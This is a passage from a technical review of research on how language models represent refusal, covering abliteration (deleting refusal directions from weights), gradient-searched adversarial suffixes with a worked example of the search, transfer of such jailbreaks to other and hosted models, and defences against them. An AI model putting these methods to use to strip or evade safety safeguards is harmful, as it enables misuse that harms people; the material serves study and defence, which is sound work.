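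Marshall and colleagues tested the method on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than plain addition. The correction helped most clearly in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that, unlike most current language models, reads text by updating a running memory. Plain deletion made this model output strings of digits and word fragments, but with the correction it wrote coherent text. This result comes from only one model of an unusual design. The test scores of Arditi and colleagues' 13 models were mostly unchanged, which suggests that ordinary chat models usually tolerate the displacement. The correction matters most when the harmless average is far from zero along the direction, and it would do nothing if that average were zero.

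The corrected method was also imperfect. It gave the best control when Marshall and colleagues pushed activations slightly past the two averages. They take this as a sign that the direction may be inaccurate or that deletion may not erase all the information.

A difference in means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests, including their topics and wording. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a result by Petrov, who chose harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones and obtained a direction that did not control refusal. It is not clear why. Topic may have been part of what made the usual direction work, or the closely matched requests may have left too small a difference to measure well.

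### Several directions that control refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea of a single refusal direction. They used gradients, rather than a difference in means, to search for directions with the desired effects on refusal, and penalised any whose deletion changed replies to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, deleting these directions ended refusals about as well as deleting the difference in means, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average.

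The team then looked for regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of several mutually perpendicular directions and every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and deleted them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. More of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models. One possible reason is that larger models have room for more distinct directions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 uses 5,120 numbers per token, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

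Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one refusal direction from Gemma 2 2B, a perpendicular one became weaker in the later layers, and vice versa. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if deleting either one doesn't change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer tested. They found several such directions in each model, although each new one was generally less effective than the last.

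The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from deleting several of these independent directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction deleted, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from deleting the difference in means alone. Deleting several differences in means, taken from different layers, did not produce a similar increase. However, deleting a single difference in means worked about as well as deleting three independent directions, and the comparison covers only one small model.

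The search method also limits what the result can show. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced by deleting or adding the difference in means, so the search favoured directions that reproduced the effect of the original one. A search through thousands of dimensions might also find directions that affect the output when altered but play no part in ordinary refusals. The team partly answered this concern by showing that changes to the input text alone could suppress one of the independent directions.

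Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected 11 groups of requests that a model might decline, for reasons that included danger, missing information, abilities the model lacks, and questions that assume it has a body. For each group, they calculated a difference-in-means direction in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 out of 1, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or lack of ability formed another.

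Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as the strength increased. At the strengths reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of both kinds of request, whichever direction was added. Refusal rates can't differ much between directions when the model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off at lower strengths, where some of the non-safety directions took effect only slightly more gradually. The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. One led the model to stress that it was not human, another led to short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

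To explain why the refusal rates were so similar, the team used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one style or subject. Pushing along any of the 11 directions probably strengthens the shared features, which would explain the similarity.

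### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their direction represented refusal or harm. A model might judge that a request is harmful in one step and decide to refuse it in another. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for these two steps at different positions in the input. A chat model reads the user's request and then a few marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last marker.

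Models refuse most harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart in typical cases. Zhao and colleagues examined the mistakes: harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these mistakes resembled those for other requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the last marker, they resembled those for other requests with the same outcome, whether answered or refused. The result suggests that the model registers harm first and settles on refusal a few tokens later. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, in the version posted to an online forum, acknowledges that the model may instead have misjudged how harmful those requests were, which would also explain the pattern at the last marker.

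An intervention gave stronger evidence. Adding either a harm direction or a refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. The team then appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm result is hard to explain if the harm direction only promotes refusing words, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The refusal result is less conclusive, because a push towards refusal may favour the word "No" regardless of how the model represents harm.

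Several other studies support some separation between representations of harm and refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified features for particular kinds of harm and, further downstream, features for refusal itself, which had a stronger effect on whether the model refused. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detected harm around the middle of the network, in much the same way across languages. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (similarity of at most 0.10). *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found only weak similarity between the two representations, which it calls "partially distinct".

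*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that harm and refusal directions were closely aligned in the models where both could be estimated, at 76% to 97% of the maximum similarity. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows how a low similarity can arise by accident. The paper first found a similarity of about 0.1 and concluded that refusal depended on something separate from harm. It then compared harmful and harmless requests in both alarming and neutral wording. The model refused every harmful request in either wording, but also 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. These needless refusals had lowered the similarity, so the paper withdrew its conclusion.

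The similarity between two directions therefore depends heavily on the requests used to calculate them, so interventions such as the added question are better evidence than similarity. They suggest that recognising harm and refusing are distinct but closely connected, since strengthening the recognition of harm also produces refusal.

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, removing refusal can leave its recognition of harm largely intact. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal harm signal changed little even after further training taught a model to accept harmful requests. They used this signal to build a detector of harmful prompts. On Qwen2, the detector caught 75% of requests disguised with persuasive language, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, caught 17.8%. Like other filters, such a detector would protect a hosted model but not a downloaded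 copy.

Deleting the refusal direction also appears to leave a model's knowledge intact. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models answered correctly about as often on questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. Deleting the direction left their choices essentially unchanged, which suggests that it encodes whether to answer but little of the answer itself. The evidence about the direction was much clearer in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen3-8B.

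### How many directions must be removed

A model may represent refusal along many directions and still stop refusing when someone deletes only one. Suppose that two activations, a and b, both rise on harmful requests, and that the model refuses whenever a + b is more than 5. A harmful request with a = 3 and b = 3 totals 6, so the model refuses. Deleting either activation lowers the total to 3, and the model answers. Adding 6 to either activation makes the model refuse a harmless request with a = 0 and b = 0.

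Both directions pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency. They are perpendicular, so deleting one doesn't change the value of the other. Every mixture of the two also works, because deleting it leaves a total of 3 or less. The two directions therefore form a cone like those Wollschläger and colleagues found. Yet the decision depends only on the total, and a single deletion ends the refusal.

A model could also refuse through a chain of steps, in which one direction represents harm, a second carries the decision to refuse, and a third produces the words of the refusal. An attacker could then stop the refusal by deleting any one of the three directions.

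An attacker has to delete more than one direction when different requests trigger refusal by different routes. Suppose that some harmful requests raise only a and others raise only b, in each case to 6, and that the model refuses if either is more than 2. Deleting a leaves the refusals that depend on b. Deleting the direction halfway between the two lowers each 6 to 3, which is still above the threshold. No single direction can end both kinds of refusal, so the attacker would have to delete two.

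To find out which case a real model resembles, researchers have to compare the effects of deleting different numbers of directions. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, deleting and adding sets of one, two, three and five directions. They counted an attempt as successful only if the reply was also coherent. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction worked nearly as well as several, and different ways of calculating it gave different directions that worked about equally well. Deletion still worked when the models were instructed to refuse harmful requests, unlike in Llama 2.

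Refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything were much harder to remove. Even after intervening on five directions calculated from such refusals, Llama continued to refuse and Qwen's replies became incoherent. Directions calculated from harmful requests had little effect on these refusals. Attackers write the instructions themselves, so they don't need to remove such refusals, but the result shows that removing one kind of refusal can leave another in place. The study tested only two small models, with 50 requests for each condition.

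Joad and colleagues also found that deletion was more selective than addition. After they deleted a direction based on safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests they had other reasons to decline, such as missing information. On a pooled set of harmful requests, deleting that direction ended only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2, which is hard to reconcile with the team's report that the same deletion removed most safety refusals. Deleting a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 groups ended 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% of refusals in the same three models. The narrower directions may have failed only because a narrow sample of requests gives a poor estimate of what the different refusals share. Since the mixture is still a single direction, their failure does not show that an attacker has to delete several.

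Languages can differ in a similar way. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian was closely aligned with the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was nearly perpendicular to it. But the refusal signal for Bashkir was strongest later in the network, so part of the apparent difference may come from comparing the two languages at the same layer.

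Removing refusal by deleting a single direction may be harder in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) concludes that a single direction does not separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in these models as in ordinary chat models. The obstacle may be that deletion also damages general ability, and further deletions would not necessarily fix that.

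Young reviews the evidence on both sides and concludes that a representation with many dimensions does not prove that several directions must be removed. A model that still refuses after one direction is deleted does not necessarily represent refusal in a more complex way, either. Its later layers may compensate for the missing part, or its design may let some of the deleted direction back into the residual stream. The direction may also have been estimated poorly, which some defences deliberately try to cause.

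## Transfer experiments between models

A refusal direction is only meaningful in the model it came from, because the same direction in another model's activations represents something else. But someone who finds text that stops one model from refusing can try it on any other model, including a hosted one. In the experiments below, such text worked on a second model between 1% and 48% of the time.

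### Searching for text with gradients

In 2023, Zou and co-workers published the best-known method for finding such text automatically. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the method appends a short string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. It then changes the suffix one token at a time, testing a batch of possible replacements at each step and keeping the one that makes an agreeable opening to the reply most likely. This works because refusal in many models depends on the first few words of the reply. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

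Blind guessing would almost never find a good suffix. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, which allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens, as Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, point out. The gradient narrows the choice. A model converts each token to a list of numbers before the first layer, so a local linear approximation can predict the effect of replacing one token with another. The search tries to lower a number called the loss, which falls as the agreeable opening becomes more likely. If g is the gradient of the loss at the current token, and e_old and e_new are the lists for the current token and its replacement, the predicted change in the loss is

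g·(e_new − e_old).

For example, let the current token be at (1, 1) and the gradient be (2, −1). Replacing the token with one at (0, 2) should change the loss by 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. A token at (1, 2) should change it by −1, and one at (2, 1) by +2. The search drops the third candidate and runs the real model on the other two.

These predictions are often wrong because the search can't take a smaller step than replacing a whole token, and there are no tokens between (1, 1) and (0, 2). The real changes might be +0.5 for the first candidate and −0.8 for the second. The search would then keep the second, calculate a new gradient and repeat.

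The loss is only a rough guide to whether the model will comply, as Du and colleagues' defence shows. They gave three chat models an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and trained it so that certain rare "trap" tokens would attract a gradient search without leading to harmful replies. Two gradient-guided searches reduced the loss further from its starting value on the defended models than on the originals. But they obtained harmful replies in only 14 of 600 attempts on the defended models, compared with 197 of 600 on the originals.

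### How suffixes affect the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues measured how an adversarial suffix changes activations along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with an effective adversarial suffix, and with a suffix of random tokens of the same length. At the last input token, activations for the plain requests aligned strongly with the refusal direction, and adding random tokens hardly changed this. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment was about as weak as for harmless requests.

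The team also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. These eight normally drew on the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew more on the suffix and added much less to the refusal direction. The suffix therefore has a similar effect to removing the direction, without changing the weights.

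This evidence comes from one suffix and one model, and the team did not test whether restoring the direction would bring the refusals back. It also appears to conflict with the earlier finding by Zou and others that adversarial suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be correct if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest, and the suffix changes only the representation of refusal.

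A larger study found the same pattern in four chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on every model. The three most successful suffixes for each model greatly reduced the alignment of harmful requests with the refusal direction, while the three least successful reduced it only slightly.

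Requests with suffixes may still be distinguishable from harmless ones. Derya and Sunar measured how closely prompts aligned with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. Adversarial prompts produced an inconsistent pattern that neither harmless nor ordinary harmful requests showed, and a detector based on this pattern separated the prompts almost perfectly. Attackers who knew exactly how the detector worked achieved a success rate of 7% at best, using 13 times as much computation. The adversarial prompts came from a search that deliberately suppressed the refusal direction, so other suffixes may produce a weaker pattern.

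### Transfer between requests

A suffix made for one request often works on others. Ball and colleagues tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model, and looked for properties that predicted success. They measured how far each request initially lay along the refusal direction, and how far the suffix pushed it back and moved it sideways. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves a request from (5, 2) to (2, 3). The request started at 5 along the refusal direction, and the suffix pushed it back by 3 and sideways by 1.

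The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor of success in three of the four models. In Qwen 2.5, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21, with the other measures at their averages. In Llama 3.2, it multiplied them by about 3. In Vicuna, the starting position mattered most, and requests further along the refusal direction were harder to unlock. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, positive in two models and negative in the other two. Together, the measures explained 19% to 69% of the variation in success, depending on the model.

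How similar the original and new requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Mistral-7B, where suffixes worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time. The subject of the original request made little difference, and poorly optimised suffixes did about as well as good ones. Both results fit the idea that the search finds a general way to weaken refusal, although a weak safeguard like Mistral's may fail under almost any disturbance.

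### Transfer between models

Ball and colleagues also exchanged suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. The researchers describe this as transfer from a better-aligned model to a less aligned one. Part of the reason may be that Qwen is easy to attack, since it was also the most vulnerable of the four models to its own suffixes.

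Du and colleagues tested suffixes from three source models on the same targets, which helps to separate the two explanations. They used a search method designed to produce transferable suffixes. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded with no defence in place.

| Target | Suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B | Suffixes from Llama-3-8B | Suffixes from Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 89 | 38 | 81 |
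| Llama-2 7B | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen2 14B | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 25 | 47 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (hosted) | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (hosted) | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Suffixes worked much less often on other models than on the model they were made for. Those from Qwen worked 89% of the time on Qwen and about 10% on average on the other seven models. Llama 3 was the hardest of the three source models to break, yet its suffixes were the best or close to the best on every target, so differences in the targets' vulnerability can't explain their success. One possible reason is that overcoming stronger refusal requires a suffix with a stronger effect, which also transfers better, but three source models are too few to establish this.

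Success also depends heavily on the target. Attacks on Yi-1.5 succeeded up to 48% of the time, and suffixes did not always transfer well within a model family. Suffixes from Qwen 2.5 worked in only 3% of attempts against the older Qwen2, but in 22% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the lowest rates may include requests that the target would have answered anyway, which Ball and colleagues excluded from their comparison. The hosted models in the table are also several generations old. Arditi and colleagues, citing work by Meade and co-workers, had already described transfer from open-weight models to hosted ones as unclear.

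In Du and colleagues' tests, suffixes found on each original model never worked on the copy fine-tuned with an adapter. They had trained the adapter specifically to defeat suffix searches, so the result is weak evidence about copies that companies fine-tune for ordinary purposes. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a predictor using the activations of an original Llama 2 model identified, with about 75% accuracy, which prompts would work on a fine-tuned version left out of the predictor's training.

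Du and colleagues' overall attack success rate also makes their defence look better than it is. They give the rate as below 0.01% in their summary, but the average in their results is 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. They also count a harmful reply as a success for the defence if the suffix contained a trap token, because a provider could then trace the attack. About 8% of attempts on the defended models (124 of 1,500) produced harmful replies, and 109 of those were traceable. Tracing offers no protection when attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers.

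### The shared-representation hypothesis

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that jailbreaks transfer between models because models represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representations is likely to exploit the same flaw in another's. If so, transfer should be strongest between the most similar models.

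Their similarity measure can compare models whose activations differ in length. They gave each model 10,000 ordinary instructions and listed, for each instruction, the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the lists had five neighbours instead of 100, one model's list for an instruction might contain instructions 1 to 5 and another's 3 to 7. The lists would share three of the seven instructions, so the similarity for that instruction would be about 0.43. Because the instructions are harmless, the measure should not just reflect how the models refuse.

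The team then ran 10,329 adversarial prompts, made with 33 existing techniques, on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they calculated how well a prompt's average harm score on the first predicted whether it would work on the second. Prediction was never poor between highly similar models. It varied widely between less similar models, and some of those pairs also showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

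This tests whether the same prompts work on both models, not how often they work. Two models that resist nearly every prompt would still score well if the same few worked on both. Similar models also tend to come from the same developer and may share training data and safety methods, so similarity might accompany transfer without causing it.

To test whether similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In three pairs of models from different families, this raised similarity by 0.10 to 0.14, and jailbreak prompts that worked well on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. However, imitation teaches more than representations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of similarity. The increase in transfer also did not closely follow the increase in similarity during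 training, which the team suggests is because they measured similarity at only one layer. They also found that weaker judges greatly overstated transfer, because they counted replies that contained neither a refusal nor harmful content as successful jailbreaks.

Wertheizer and colleagues obtained a more mixed result with suffixes found by gradient search. One of their similarity measures compares how two models arrange the same requests relative to one another. Within model families, this measure had a rank correlation of +0.91 with the success rate of transferred suffixes. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models showed slightly less transfer. Three other measures also correlated positively within families and negatively between them. The hypothesis may hold only among closely related models, or differences in the strength of the targets' safeguards may hide the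 effect of similarity between families.

If shared representations cause transfer, making a model represent harmful requests differently from other models should protect it. Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence on this idea by training an adapter to arrange a model's activations for harmful requests differently from another model's. The adapter was also trained to strengthen refusal and preserve ordinary behaviour. Transferred suffixes then worked at most 1.1% of the time on each of five models. On Mistral, they had worked 36% of the time without the defence.

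A control experiment weakens the link to the hypothesis. When the team dropped only the goal of pushing Mistral away from the other model, the suffixes' success rate on Mistral still fell to zero, although Mistral was about twice as similar to the other model on harmful requests as under the full method. The model had instead become far too cautious, with unnecessary refusals rising by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 under the full method. Changing the shared arrangement apparently helped the model remain useful, but it wasn't needed to stop the suffixes.

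The defence also protects less when attackers can work on the defended model directly, as with open weights. Attacks that altered the numbers representing the input, instead of choosing real tokens, still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

### Parts of a model as stand-ins

Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (*Targeting Alignment*, 2025) reasoned that safety training in effect gives a model an internal classifier that sorts requests into those to answer and those to refuse. To approximate this classifier, they kept only part of the network and trained a small add-on to predict whether the whole model would refuse. About 20% of the network was enough for an F1 score above 80%.

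The F1 score combines the share of predicted refusals that are correct with the share of real refusals that the stand-in predicts. If a model refuses 100 requests and the stand-in predicts 100 refusals, 80 of them correctly, both shares and the F1 score are 80%, and the stand-in misses 20 refusals. On unfamiliar data or adversarial text, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues needed about half of the network. An attacker would most want an accurate stand-in on adversarial text, so the practical saving is smaller than the first figure suggests.

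*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied blocks of weights from safety-trained models into the corresponding base models to find which ones transferred refusal. Most of the effect came from the middle layers and from the components that process each token separately. Copying more blocks did not reliably produce more refusal, and copying some selections of these components worked better than copying all of them.

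A much smaller model can also guide a search on a larger one. Du and colleagues describe a method that uses a model such as GPT-2 to discard weak candidates before testing the rest on the target.

### One direction across languages

A refusal direction can't be moved directly from one model to another, but it may work across languages within the same model. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) calculated a direction from English requests and deleted it while models answered harmful requests in other languages. It then repeated the test with directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Deleting any of these three directions raised compliance to near or above 90% in every language tested.

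The models already refused harmful requests in those three languages, as they did in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extended the test to languages with less training data. The English direction worked in all of them. The Belarusian direction also worked across languages, even though the model complied with more harmful requests in Belarusian than in English. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably reduce refusals in any language, including their own.

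The Bashkir and Tajik directions probably failed because of how researchers calculate them. A difference in means captures refusal only if the model treats harmful and harmless requests differently. If it answers nearly all the harmful requests in Bashkir, the two averages may differ mainly in topic and wording, and deleting that difference does not affect refusals. The directions failed even in languages where the model refused often, so their failure can't be explained only by how few refusals there were to remove in Bashkir and Tajik.

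The failure of the Bashkir and Tajik directions is therefore weak evidence that those languages have their own refusal mechanism, and because the English direction worked, the model seems to use much the same mechanism in every language. Training a model to refuse in more languages would probably stop people from bypassing its safeguards by translating a request, but might not protect against someone who deletes the English direction.

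## Comparative tests of released models

Arditi and colleagues published their removal experiments in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Developers have since changed their training methods, and the creator of a newer removal method reports that deleting a direction often fails on recent models. In November 2026, Young published what appears to be the first independent test of that claim. Other comparisons have measured what else changes when someone removes a model's refusals.

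### Older and newer releases

Young compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. In four of the pairs, which come from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families, the models have 22 to 32 billion parameters and were released 9 to 23 months apart. The fifth pair consists of two smaller Qwen models.

Young used two kinds of edit. Direction-based methods delete one or a few directions. Young applied three of these to every model, and a fourth to the small pair. The optimisation-based method adjusts the weights in parts of the network until their outputs on harmful requests resemble their outputs on harmless ones, while changing the outputs on harmless requests as little as possible. It doesn't estimate a direction, so it can disrupt refusal without assuming anything about how the model represents it.

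For each model and method, software tried 100 variants of the edit and kept the one that left the fewest refusals, provided that it only slightly changed the model's first-token probabilities in replies to harmless requests. Young limited this change to a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.1. The divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible first tokens, where P is a token's probability before the edit and Q is its probability afterwards. For example, if a model begins half its replies with "Sure" and half with "The", and an edit changes those shares to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.09, which is just within the limit.

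Young then gave the models 972 harmful requests set aside for the test and used an automatic judge, WildGuard, to classify each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
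| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Young had predicted that the newer model would keep more of its refusals after every kind of edit. None of the four larger pairs fit that prediction. The OLMo pair comes closest to showing growing resistance, at least to direction-based removal. Its two models refused about equally often before editing, but afterwards the older one refused 21% of requests on average and the newer one 58%. In the Mistral Small pair, the newer model was much more cautious before editing, and direction-based removal eliminated the difference. In the two Qwen pairs, the gap after direction-based removal was about as large as before, so it may only reflect a more cautious starting point.

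Testing only one method could make a vulnerable model appear highly resistant. The simplest direction-based edit did not reduce refusals in Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimisation-based edit reduced its refusals to 0.6%.

The results also depended on the source of the requests. Young had compiled 200 of them from collections of malicious-code requests, and the other 772 came from four public benchmarks. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public ones. The +4.7 in the table is the average of these two differences, weighted by the number of requests: (200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972. Gemma therefore appears to have become harder to edit when tested on the code requests alone, but slightly easier when tested on the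 public benchmarks alone.

### The limits of a single run

The search for an edit starts with random attempts, so running it again can produce a different result. Young ran it twice only for the small pair. Refusal rates differed between the two runs by a median of 9.4 points, and by as much as 25.2. After the optimisation-based edit, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older one's in the first run and equal to it in the second.

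From these repeats, Young estimated that the refusal rate after a single search has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Comparing two models involves two searches, so the standard deviation of the difference is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. A difference has to exceed about twice that, or 26 points, before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only five of the 16 differences between the larger models, counting each method separately, exceeded this threshold.

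Even that may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that results vary equally at all refusal rates. If they instead vary less near 0% and 100% than in between, only one of the 16 differences stands out. When Young averaged the direction-based methods, the OLMo increase was the only change in the larger pairs that exceeded the variation between runs under both assumptions. Both calculations also assume that large models vary as much as the small ones Young tested twice.

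More runs would show whether a difference is real, but not what causes it, because newer releases also differ from older ones in size, design and training data. For instance, the Gemma and OLMo models contain a normalisation step that lets part of a deleted direction back into the residual stream. Young corrected one direction-based method for this, and the newer OLMo model still refused 57 points more than the older one. The normalisation step doesn't explain the gap for that method, but Young did not test whether safety training does.

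The results are also weak evidence of what a more persistent attacker could do. Other people had already published modified versions of some of these models. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, against 14.0% for the best of Young's edits. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. Both public versions had average test scores within a point of the original model's. Young therefore measured OLMo's resistance only to particular methods on a limited budget.

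### Ordinary abilities after an edit

Arditi and colleagues found that most test scores barely changed after direction removal, but scores can fall much further with other models and methods. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four removal tools across 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For most of the models, it reports only whether the tools worked or how many refusals were left, and it compares test scores before and after editing for just three.

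Scores for general knowledge and common sense changed by less than 2 points in those three models. Changes in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81, both in Yi-1.5 9B but with different editing tools. The gain is within the test's margin of error, but the loss, from 70.89% to 52.08%, is far outside it.

This does not establish that one tool damages a model's abilities less than another. Young edited each model only once with each tool, and the main results include refusal counts only for the tool that caused the large loss. The other tools may have preserved more mathematical ability because they removed less refusal.

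The change in the first predicted token was a poor indicator of the damage. The table shows the three models after editing with the tool that caused the large loss.

| Model | First-token KL divergence | Change in mathematics score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | −4.47 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.248 | −18.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | −0.15 |

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Young found the same problem in a 2026 study of 56 edited models. First-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in average test scores (−0.03). A measure that covered whole replies had a stronger correlation (−0.48). When Young corrected for the normalisation step in Gemma-4-31B, the edit stayed within the first-token limit, yet the model's score fell by an average of 21.4 points over five tests and by 53 points on one programming test.

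That was an extreme case. Among the 42 models in the main comparison, average scores changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. Editing also made nearly all of them less likely to refuse harmless requests, which some users would consider an improvement.

A test that checks only the first token can miss serious damage because errors build up over a long answer. If a model solves a problem in ten steps, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If an edit raises the chance of a mistake to 3% at each step, that falls to about 74% (0.97¹⁰), even though the opening words may be the same.

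Even a small edit to the weights can weaken qualities unrelated to refusal. Suppose that refusal lies along (1, 0) and the model represents an unrelated quality along (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the refusal direction leaves (0, 0.8), so the unrelated quality loses a fifth of its strength. The edit removes only one dimension, but it weakens everything that partly overlaps with that dimension. Standard tests would not detect this if the affected quality were something like caution or optimism.

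### Decisions that involve no refusal

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes of this kind in a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, read analysts' notes and a debate about companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether each share price would rise or fall. The original and abliterated versions of each model received identical material. Each version made five decisions a week on each of 60 companies for 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 overall, and none of the four versions ever refused.

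The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both versions faced the same market, and the gap also appeared in falling weeks, so a rising market alone doesn't explain it. The abliterated versions were not better investors, and no version showed any skill at predicting prices.

Other changes differed between the two models. Qwen's average reported confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. The original Qwen chose the shortest time horizon, one week, for about 95% of its bets, and the abliterated version for about 55%. Both versions of Gemma nearly always chose one week.

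The original models never refused in this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. This counts against the explanation that a model without refusals simply speaks more freely. Fafuła rejects that explanation on the grounds that it should have made both models more confident. This argument is fairly weak, because the fall in Gemma's confidence was tiny, though statistically distinguishable from zero.

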